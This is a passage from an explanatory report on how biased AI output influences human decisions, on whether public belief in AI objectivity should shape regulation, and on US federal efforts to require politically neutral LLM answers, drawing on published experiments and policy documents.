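|---|---|
| No advice | 50% |
| Advice labelled "human" | 62% |
| Same advice labelled "AI" | 70% |

The advice adds 12 points even when people think a human wrote it, and the AI label adds another 8. A study without the human-labelled group would find a difference of 20 points, and its readers might attribute all of it to trust in AI.

The effect of the label is also harder to detect. The researchers would need about 265 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the 12-point difference, but about 550 for the 8-point difference.

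Even if the 8 points were reliable, they would not prove that people followed the AI because they thought it was impartial. People might think it is more accurate, or find a bad choice easier to defend if a machine recommended it. Researchers could test this by telling half of the AI group that an audit had found the system unfair to women. If the 8 points then disappeared, belief in impartiality would be a likely cause, though the audit result might also make people doubt the system's accuracy.

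### Hiring with a biased assistant

The largest experiment on biased hiring advice, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), had no group that was told the advice came from a human. Its 528 American participants screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, included to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Anyone who rejected him had to pick both men from one pair and only one from the other.

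Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI with varying degrees of racial bias. The team based the moderate bias on tests of three real embedding models and made the severe bias as extreme as possible. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
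|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

People were even-handed when they decided without AI. When the AI was moderately biased, they copied it almost exactly, whichever group it favoured, and when it was severely biased, they resisted a little. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". She also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review. If reviewers behave like these participants, that review gives applicants little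 protection from the AI's bias.

The experiment measures only the effect of exposure to biased advice. A human colleague's recommendations might have had the same influence, especially since the candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by using the advice to break the tie. The simulated bias was also far larger than the gaps that recent audits of LLMs have found in hiring.

Participants who thought the AI's recommendations were good or important tended to make more biased choices. But those who called them poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. So a high opinion of the advice may strengthen its effect, but people can be influenced without one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the questions were about quality and importance, which someone can rate highly without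 thinking the recommendations impartial.

### Following advice that is visibly wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. The hiring experiment doesn't demonstrate it clearly, because none of the four qualified candidates was a wrong choice. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task with right and wrong answers. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples with dark and light cells and diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was in the majority. A supposed AI gave the right diagnosis for most samples but always the wrong one for samples with a 40/60 split. The AI's bias was a systematic error on one kind of picture, not unequal treatment of people.

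In the first of three experiments, with 169 students, those who had the AI's help misdiagnosed an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. In the second, with 199 people, the error rates on these samples were 35% with the AI and 6% without it. When the researchers then took the AI away, the people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. In the third experiment, the error rate fell even less after the AI was taken away, from 37% to 33%. People who had used the AI also tended to classify new, evenly split samples the way it would have.

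An employer or hospital that withdraws a biased tool may therefore have to retrain the staff who used it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a follow-up study, cites a case in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. In its own experiments, warning people about the risk of AI error reduced the effect.

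In the first two experiments, participants who copied more of the AI's mistakes thought it was more accurate (correlations of 0.56 and 0.61). But Vicente and Matute asked about accuracy only after the task, so participants may have trusted the AI because they failed to spot its mistakes. In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants noticed mistakes and the correlation disappeared, but many still relied on the recommendations. Inattention may explain this better than trust does, since a bright "positive" label is easier to read than a field of coloured dots.

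These experiments compared the AI's help with no help, so they too measure the effect of exposure. Professional training does not necessarily protect people. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier study by Adam and colleagues in which an algorithm's biased recommendations about mental health emergencies strongly influenced both experts and lay people. Both groups made unbiased decisions without the recommendations.

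### Slanted summaries

Much LLM text contains no recommendation, but its wording can still influence readers. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues with 1,912 Americans. Participants read about two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries and others read GPT-4o summaries, all factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as strikes, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

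Readers' average score was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries. This is a small political shift relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing, readers across the political spectrum moved to the left. A conservative framing mainly moved readers who were already conservative. The researchers compared different texts rather than the same text with different author labels, so the study does not show whether readers would have resisted the same words from a human historian.

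The effect was much larger in an experiment on product reviews, where the bias was a change of tone. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or LLM summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely".

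The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive, so the figure does not describe a typical summary. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models changed the sentiment of the text in 21.86% of cases, while the university's later article gives 26.5%. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. Here too the experiment isolates only the effect of exposure, because a shopper who reads a glowing summary cannot know that the original was a complaint, whatever she thinks of AI.

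If people gave chatbots special trust, using one to research politics should change their views more than using a search engine does. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,147 people in Britain, who researched issues such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups learned about the same amount and moved equally towards progressive views. In a further study with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's opinions made no difference either. Yet in the team's survey, 62% of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral.

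The trial counts against the idea that chatbots are unusually able to change people's opinions, although it did not compare labels or start with output known to be biased. Its topics may explain why its result differs from the history experiment's. Most people already have views on immigration, and Karell expected that well-known events would have produced no effect in his study either.

### The same answers under different labels

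Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran the experiment missing from the other studies. They showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. It had amplified the slight human bias because favouring the more common answer is a good strategy when the training data are noisy. People who learned from the same answers chose "more sad" only about 55% of the time.

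New participants then judged 300 sets each. After each judgement they saw a partner's answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both where the partner's answers came from and what participants believed about their source, with 50 people in each combination:

| Real source of the answers | Label | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Increase in their own "more sad" judgements |
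|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

The AI label roughly doubled how often people deferred to the classifier, from 16.8% to 32.7%. Human answers labeled as AI were also far more persuasive than AI answers labeled as human. This is direct evidence that people's beliefs about the source of biased advice can increase its influence.

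The last column shows the bias in participants' first judgements, before they saw the partner's answer. The real source of the answers affected this bias more than the label did. Averaged over the two labels, the classifier's answers added about 3.5 points more than human answers did, while the AI label added about 2 points. The label had no significant effect overall, but its effect grew during the experiment. By the last block of trials, people who knew they were dealing with an AI chose "more sad" 61.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for those who thought the same answers came from a person.

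However, the labels differed in more than the words "AI" and "human". Participants read that the AI "was trained to perform the task", whereas the human was another participant. They may have deferred to the AI because of its training, and might have deferred as much to a trained human. They also had good reason to think software would be better at averaging 12 faces in half a second, but that is a belief about accuracy, not fairness between groups. The classifier was also not an LLM, and misjudging the faces harmed no one.

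In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot studied a social bias. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. But no group saw the same pictures attributed to a human photographer, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing the pictures, not the effect of participants' beliefs about AI.

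People may not notice such influence. In a task with moving dots, one algorithm was accurate and another consistently overestimated how many were moving to the right. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had changed their judgements by about the same amount.

### Less anger and fewer challenges

Belief in AI objectivity could also do harm after a decision, if it makes people less likely to complain. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported eight studies of this. Participants typically read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first screener consistently rated them lower. Some were told the screener was a human resources specialist, others that it was a "self-learning AI system". Everything else was the same, so these experiments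 do vary what people believe about the source of the ratings.

In the first study, participants rated the algorithm 51 out of 100 for objectivity and the human 25, although both had discriminated in the same way. They also saw the algorithm's actions as somewhat less discriminatory (80 versus 89). In the second study, with 770 people in the analysis, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human. The result was not significant after the first 240 participants, so the researchers announced a larger sample and continued, which can raise the chance of a false positive. But five further studies found the same pattern, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, where the effect was smaller.

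People appear to be less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a human mainly because they think an algorithm has no prejudiced motive. When participants read that the programmers worked for a company known for sexism, the algorithm provoked as much outrage as the human did. Ignorance about AI does not explain the gap. Among 155 Norwegian technology workers, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

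It can be reasonable to feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. An algorithm doesn't dislike women, and people usually judge a deliberate wrong more harshly than an accidental one. But the rejected applicants lose the same jobs either way, so it matters whether the company is still held responsible. The findings on this are mixed. Participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. But in the study that measured outrage at the company itself, people were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm before they learned of any discrimination. After they learned of it, outrage was 64.5 when the company had used an algorithm and 60.2 when it had used a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

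Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) come closer to testing belief in impartiality. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, they found that people think algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally, and so are less likely to see an unequal result as biased. Members of stigmatised groups made the same assumption. This assumption made people more willing to endorse stereotypes that fuel discrimination and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. For example, if an algorithm rejects most of the women who apply, someone who trusts its fairness may conclude that the women were less qualified.

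Xu, Yu and Peng (2022), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, found that people want to punish algorithmic discrimination less than human discrimination. *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, if an AI had made it. That is reasonable if the decision was sound, but it could stop someone from appealing against a biased one.

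None of these experiments used an LLM, and people may react differently to a chatbot because it seems more human than a scoring program. Bigman and colleagues tested part of this by describing the same algorithm either as a mathematical tool or as humanlike, with tastes and opinions. People attributed more prejudice to the algorithm when it was described as humanlike (60 versus 46), but their outrage stayed at about 52. The scenarios were also fictional, and people who report less anger on a questionnaire might still file a complaint in real life.

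### When people distrust AI, or are right to trust it

The AI label can also reduce the influence of biased output. In the invented example, if only 58% had chosen the man after AI-labelled advice, the label would have reduced the effect of the advice by 4 percentage points. Berkeley Dietvorst's experiments on aversion to algorithms make such a reduction plausible. *Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence* cites earlier research that found a bias against work produced by AI, but notes that people may dislike the text itself rather than its source. Studies of distrust, like studies of trust, therefore need to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

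Even where people do trust an AI more than a human, the result may be fairer decisions. Suppose a recruiter on her own would rate one group *h* points below an equally qualified group, and the model would rate it *m* points below. If she gives the model a weight of *w*, the final gap is:

gap = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*

If the human's gap is 6 points and the model's is 1, the final gap is 4.75 points when she gives the model a quarter of the weight and 2.25 when she gives it three quarters. More trust narrows the final gap when the model's gap is smaller than hers and widens it when the model's gap is larger, as in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where participants showed no racial preference until they used a biased AI.

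Real employers may not be so even-handed. In the experiment with about 83,000 applications, large US companies favoured White names, whereas some recent LLMs show no reliable gap in similar tests. The tests are not directly comparable, but an employer who replaced a biased recruiter with one of these models could well reduce discrimination. Accurate software can also improve people's judgement. In Glickman and Sharot's task with moving dots, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with the accurate algorithm, even though they gave their answers before seeing the algorithm's.

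A model that favours a disadvantaged group is harder to judge, since its bias might offset a human bias in the other direction. People disagree about whether such a model is an improvement. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that liberals and members of racial minorities rated these "affirmative" algorithms as highly as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the racial majority rated them as badly as discriminatory ones.

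### How much of the claim is proven

The claim that belief in AI objectivity makes bias more harmful is plausible but only partly proven. There is strong evidence that biased output changes people's decisions, but most of it would look the same if nobody thought AI was impartial. Only the experiment with faces compared identical advice under both labels. The label had a large effect on how often people gave way to the advice, but this may reflect a belief in the AI's training or accuracy rather than its objectivity. The evidence on accountability is better, because several teams varied the source of the discrimination and found that people judge it more leniently when it comes from an algorithm. However, those studies used older kinds of software and asked for opinions about hypothetical cases.

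The hiring experiment would largely fill the gap if it added a group that saw the same biased recommendations attributed to an experienced human recruiter. If this group followed them as closely as others followed the AI's, correcting people's beliefs about AI would do little for applicants, and only less biased recommendations or more independent review would help. If the group followed them much less, the belief that AI is objective would be contributing to the harm.

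## Deciding whether a public belief is a reason to regulate

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a purchasing manager. The employer's LLM gives her CV 79 out of 100, one point below the cut-off. It would have given the same CV 80 under a man's name. She learns from the rejection email that software screened the applications. She assumes that a computer has no reason to favour men, concludes that the other candidates were better, and does not complain.

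The bias in this case is a reason to regulate, but it is less clear whether her belief that AI is objective is another. There are several answers, and each leads to a different rule. Some say her belief adds nothing, because the employer wronged her whatever she thought. Others see it as a product of misleading sales claims, as an obstacle to complaints, or as too changeable to base a law on.

### Discrimination is wrong whatever people believe

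The applicant would have lost the interview even if she had distrusted the software from the start. Civil rights and consumer groups tend to see the decision itself as the harm. The National Consumer Law Center, in its statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, warns of AI that repeats old discrimination in credit, housing, employment and health care. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) note in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that US employment law already forbids such discrimination, and that the law did not change when the Trump administration removed official guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025.

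This position supports a ban on discrimination and a duty to test for it, neither of which requires a survey of public opinion.

The public's belief that AI is objective can still matter to regulation, because enforcement often depends on complaints. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 100 women and each has a 2% chance of complaining. The chance that the regulator hears from at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If trust in the software cuts each woman's chance of complaining to 0.2%, the figure falls to about 18%. The women's trust may therefore determine whether anyone finds out about the discrimination, though it doesn't change how wrong the discrimination is. A regulator that tests systems on its own initiative largely avoids this problem.

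### Mistaken belief as misleading advertising

A false belief in neutrality can also distort the market. If employers assume that all screening software is impartial, a vendor that spends money to find and remove bias cannot charge more than one that doesn't. Vendors encourage this assumption. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study of vendors' public statements, in which many vendors claimed to reduce bias but gave little evidence of how they did so.

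The remedy is to make sellers prove what they claim. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning that it mattered to their choices. The agency does not have to show that the claim fooled a particular customer. The FTC has already brought such a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias.

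Even sceptics of AI regulation accept this for explicit claims. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports applying ordinary deception law when a company makes a specific claim without evidence. He objects to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which relies on what consumers supposedly expect of AI. He regards slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as harmless exaggeration. If the FTC thinks customers read a promise of neutrality into them, he wants it to provide evidence from surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what they understood from it.

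Sayyed also separates reliance from expectation. The FTC cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. But someone can skip the check and still expect a system that balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC's opponents also make unsupported claims about expectations. NCLC's Odette Williamson says people expect companies to rid AI of bias, but the statement cites no survey. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups make a stronger argument when they object that the FTC's proposal is not based on findings about consumers.

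Competition may correct some false beliefs without regulation. Sayyed notes that many AI services are cheap, used repeatedly and easy to compare side by side, although he accepts that some outputs are harder to evaluate. Comparison works quite well for political slant but badly for unequal treatment. Americans of both parties noticed slant when they saw two answers together, whereas an applicant never sees the score her CV would have received under another name. Companies may also get too little credit for fairness. Bigman and colleagues found that a company's reputation gained less when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

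A rule against false advertising would help the rejected applicant only indirectly. She did not buy the software, so if the vendor lied about it, it lied to the employer. Her own belief about the software did not cause the rejection either. The rule might lead the employer to buy a better product, but it would give her no claim of her own if the vendor had said nothing about bias.

### Applicants who never complain

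A different argument is that people who trust a machine do not challenge it, so the law has to provide for challenges. The digital rights group EFF wants businesses and public agencies that automate decisions to offer an appeal. Wilson and Caliskan recommend telling applicants when AI is used, so that they can contest the result. They point to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which for more than 50 years has required US employers to tell applicants when a credit report or background check counted against them. An appeal can also help other people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in government, observes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system.

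The best test of whether people challenge AI less does not support the argument. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study from the research institute RAND, asked 5,000 Americans about a well-qualified job seeker whom an organisation had rejected. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that either an AI or human resources staff had made the assessment, and the rest of the text was the same. Those who thought the process unfair then rated how likely they would be to take various actions in the applicant's place.

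| Response | AI decided | Humans decided |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the process unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% |
| Of these, likely to take no action | 56.5% | 56.7% |
| Of these, likely to complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% |
| Of these, likely to join a class action | 48.0% | 41.7% |

Respondents could call more than one action likely. Among the actions, only class actions showed a statistically significant difference. But the lower rows compare unlike groups, because far more people objected to the AI. Multiplying the shares gives a better comparison. About 32% of everyone who read about the AI both thought it unfair and would probably complain (0.653 × 0.485), compared with 11% of those who read about the human staff.

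The respondents objected because they doubted AI's accuracy and openness, not because they thought it was prejudiced. Among those with an opinion, a majority said that AI makes less biased decisions than people do. So people who believe AI is impartial may still appeal its decisions. But answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to behaviour, and these respondents knew that the applicant was well qualified and who had assessed her. Bigman and colleagues, who described a proven pattern of discrimination instead of one unexplained rejection, found less outrage at the algorithm.

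People from groups that face discrimination may also be less passive than the argument assumes. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) reports four experiments and one analysis of existing data on racial minorities, women and older adults. Participants reacted more negatively to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a prejudiced human would, for example by using postcodes as a stand-in for race.

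People may stay silent for reasons other than trust. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that New York City received two complaints in two years under its law on automated hiring tools. But applicants often don't know that AI screened them, according to the state comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A clue that software was involved can lead someone to complain. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, the evidence included a rejection that one applicant received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, according to The Lowdown Blog (2026). The woman in the example knew that software had screened her, but she might have kept quiet too if she had thought a human recruiter had rejected her.

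If trust does prevent complaints, a right to appeal is the wrong remedy, because the people who most need it won't use it. Even from a notice with reasons, the woman would learn only that she scored 79. The argument better supports checks that don't depend on her complaining, such as regularly reviewing a sample of rejections or letting a women's organisation demand the test results. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights of this kind to contest AI systems.

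### Beliefs that change faster than laws

The evidence on what people believe is inconsistent enough to make any rule based on it risky. Bigman and colleagues published their finding that people see less prejudice in algorithms in 2022. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported the opposite from four studies with 1,252 people. Yochanan Bigman was on both teams. Job applicants can also be sceptical. In *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, a University of Kansas researcher surveyed nearly 250 people after a simulated job application. The findings suggest that employers who call their AI unbiased will not convince applicants and may annoy them.

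Beliefs can also change within a single survey. The RAND study included a second story, about unemployment benefits. About 57% of those who read only about human decisions wanted more oversight of AI, compared with 80% of those who read two stories of bad AI decisions.

Legislation moves much more slowly. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which criticises the European Union's AI Act for overregulation, reports that the Act's duties for one class of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, have moved from August 2026 to December 2027. If lawmakers had based those duties on a survey from 2024, when they passed the Act, the survey would be three years old before anyone had to comply.

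People who find these points persuasive may prefer education. Bigman has suggested campaigns to explain that discrimination by algorithms can result from existing inequality. Education could help recruiters, who can disregard a bad score, and in the experiments with tissue samples, warnings about AI errors did make people less likely to copy them. But education would do little for the rejected woman, because a course on AI might teach her that software can discriminate but not whether it had discriminated against her.

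Public beliefs about AI change, which is a good reason not to write assumptions about them into permanent law. A ban on discrimination or a duty to test does not depend on those beliefs, so lawmakers need not delay either one.

### Less biased than the person it replaced

An employer might admit that its model is biased but argue that its recruiters were more biased. *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (2023) gives the reasoning behind this defence. Software can predict more accurately than people, who may unknowingly treat others more harshly because of their race or gender.

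If a hiring model is less biased than the recruiters it would replace, that is a strong argument against banning it. Suppose bias denies an interview to 3 in every 100 female applicants when recruiters do the screening, and to 1 in 100 when the model does. A ban would triple the number of women who lose interviews because of bias. But a woman whom the model rejected because of her sex can still fairly ask why the employer did not remove the remaining bias, especially if a better model or prompt was available.

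Public preferences do not settle whether to regulate. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker in a range of situations, and argued that democratic policy must consider their views. The RAND respondents judged algorithms more harshly, but they were reacting to a bad outcome. People may like the idea of a quick, impartial machine but object when it turns someone down. A preference that rests on a mistaken belief about bias should also count for less than an informed one.

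Scale is a common objection to the defence. Bigman and colleagues note that one hiring administrator might discriminate against hundreds of people and an algorithm against thousands. But a large total does not defeat the defence by itself. If the model screens 10,000 women, 100 of them lose an interview because of its bias. If ten recruiters had screened 1,000 women each and bias had led each recruiter to reject 30, 300 women would have lost an interview. But if only two of the ten had been biased, the total would have been 60, and the model does more harm than the recruiters did. The employer therefore has to compare the model with all the people it replaces, not with the worst of them. It also has to compare them job by job, because an acceptable overall ratio can hide large gaps in particular positions, as the pymetrics data showed.

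When many employers use similar models, as pymetrics' clients did, the models' bias may hurt the same applicants at every employer, even if it is smaller on average than the recruiters' bias.

The lack of an appeal can also defeat the defence, though in hiring it probably seldom does. In the example, the recruiters wrongly reject 300 women and the model 100. If nobody can appeal against the model, the recruiters do less lasting harm only if appeals reverse more than two thirds of their wrongful rejections, which is unlikely when so few applicants complain. The lack of an appeal matters more in public benefits. When the RAND study described a wrongful refusal of unemployment benefits, 80% of those who thought the human process unfair said they would probably appeal. An automated system that made fewer mistakes but allowed no appeal could easily leave more people without money. Treyger and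 colleagues cite a Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of benefit claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015, damage that took years to put right.

### What a regulator should have to show

Sayyed proposes that the FTC should act against an undisclosed aim in an AI system only if consumers have a specific expectation, evidence supports it, and the departure from it is material. That is a sensible start for deception cases. A broader duty that rests on public perception, such as a compulsory warning that AI is not neutral, should require a regulator to show four things:

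1. **Bias.** The system has a specific bias in the use that the duty covers. Tests should include the deployer's own prompt and find a difference larger than irrelevant edits produce.
2. **Belief.** Many of the people whom the duty would protect hold a belief that this bias makes false. "AI is less biased than recruiters" may be true of a biased model, so a survey has to ask about the right thing.
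3. **Harm.** The belief makes people follow the biased output more or contest it less. Experiments that vary only what people believe about the output can show this.
4. **Remedy.** The duty corrects the belief or limits its effects, at a reasonable cost. Because beliefs change, the regulator should repeat the survey after two or three years and drop the duty if the belief has gone.

The FTC could collect much of this evidence before acting, since it has the power to demand information from companies.

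Current evidence does not show that the public's belief in AI's objectivity causes enough harm to justify a general duty based on it. In hiring, nobody has shown that applicants complain less because they think AI is impartial, and the RAND results suggest the opposite. In politics, most British people who had used chatbots for political information thought them neutral, but the chatbots in the British trial were no more persuasive than a search engine. Better experiments could change either conclusion.

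Most of the duties that people propose for biased AI do not need to pass this test:

| Duty | What the regulator must show about public perception |
|---|---|
| Do not discriminate | Nothing |
| Test for bias before and during use | Nothing, only a serious risk of bias |
| Have evidence for an explicit claim such as "bias-free" | Nothing beyond the claim itself, which the FTC presumes to be material |
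| Tell people about an automated decision and let them appeal | Nothing, if the decision is important and they could not otherwise find out or contest it |
| Do not imply neutrality in advertising | That reasonable customers understand the advertisement that way |
| Warn users that AI is not neutral | All four parts of the test |

An employer would therefore owe the rejected woman a tested model and a way to appeal even if surveys found that nobody trusted AI.

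## Requiring neutral answers: political slant and US federal policy

Civil rights law does not cover every kind of bias. It does not apply when a chatbot describes a tax cut in one party's language, because nobody loses a job or a loan. The US government has tried to address political slant by requiring neutral answers, first from the models it buys and then, in a July 2026 proposal, from models sold to anyone. Both attempts depend on being able to tell a neutral answer from a slanted one.

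### Three ways to measure slant

The oldest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass, a popular online test, asks how far someone agrees with 62 statements and converts the answers into a position on economic and social axes. Chatbots given such tests have usually scored left of centre. But the tests force a model to pick from fixed options. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can give different answers when they reply in their own words, or when the researcher rephrases the instruction.

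The centre of a political questionnaire is also a choice made by the people who write it. A model that supports government-run health care would look left-wing compared with the average American but ordinary compared with the average Briton.

Mirrored prompts request the same help for each side of a dispute, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and another for looser ones, rather than asking for the model's opinion. The researcher then compares the length, quality and caveats of the responses. Neutrality here means equal treatment, which suits disputes about values but not disputes in which one side has the facts wrong. People also disagree about which disputes those are. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) give the example of vaccines and autism. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five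 meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control now calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim". A model that wrote equally confident essays for both positions would pass a mirrored test but mislead the readers of one essay.

The third method is to ask users, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. An answer then counts as neutral if its ratings average to zero, which depends on who the raters are. In a hypothetical example, Republicans place an answer 0.6 points to the left of neutral and Democrats place it 0.2 points to the right. With equal numbers of each, the answer leans left by 0.2 points on average. In a city with three Democrats for every Republican, the same answer would be rated neutral (0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 × 0.2).

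A representative sample makes the choice of raters easier to defend but doesn't remove the problem. The three groups quote a 2026 paper by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who point out that even representative raters are likely to pass on the assumptions of their society at the time.

### What the tests have found

OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025, under the title *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

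- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's slant
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing to engage without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. Neutral questions got nearly neutral answers. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, and strongly worded liberal prompts produced the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations with ChatGPT are about non-political subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, so the share of political answers with a slant must be higher. At 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly the volume OpenAI reported in mid-2025, 0.01% would be 250,000 answers.

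*Measuring political bias in Claude*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic wrote the test, trained the judge and made two of the models tested, but it published the prompts and method so that others could repeat the test, and its own models did not score highest.

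These results partly agree with the user ratings, in which OpenAI's models also seemed more slanted than Google's. They differ on Grok, which did very well on Anthropic's test but was placed furthest to the left by Americans in a later run of the rating study. The two tests may not have used the same version of Grok. Even if they did, both results could be right, because a model can help each side equally when asked to and still lean one way on a question that takes no side. A rule requiring neutrality would have to specify which kind of neutrality it required.

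In the largest study of political answers, an MIT-led team including Sarah Cen and Andrew Ilyas put more than 12,000 questions about the 2024 US election to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, and collected over 16 million answers. The team examined how the answers varied during the campaign, how they changed when the prompt gave the user's demographic details, what qualities the answers associated with the candidates, and which candidate the answers implied would win.

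The study covers one election and models that are now two years old, but its design exposes a weakness in the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company published results from a single point in time, using prompts that did not describe the user. A model can pass such a test in July and answer differently in October, or when the prompt says that the user is a retired farmer. A certificate of neutrality would therefore need frequent renewal, based on tests that include descriptions of users.

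### From a purchasing rule to a rule for everyone

Federal policy on slant began with rules for the government's own purchases. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and indicates uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily see them.

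The order's main example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. This refers to Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024 after Google tried to make its output more diverse.

On 11 December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance sets no numerical limit on slant. The order had already given vendors an easier way to comply, by disclosing the model's system prompt.

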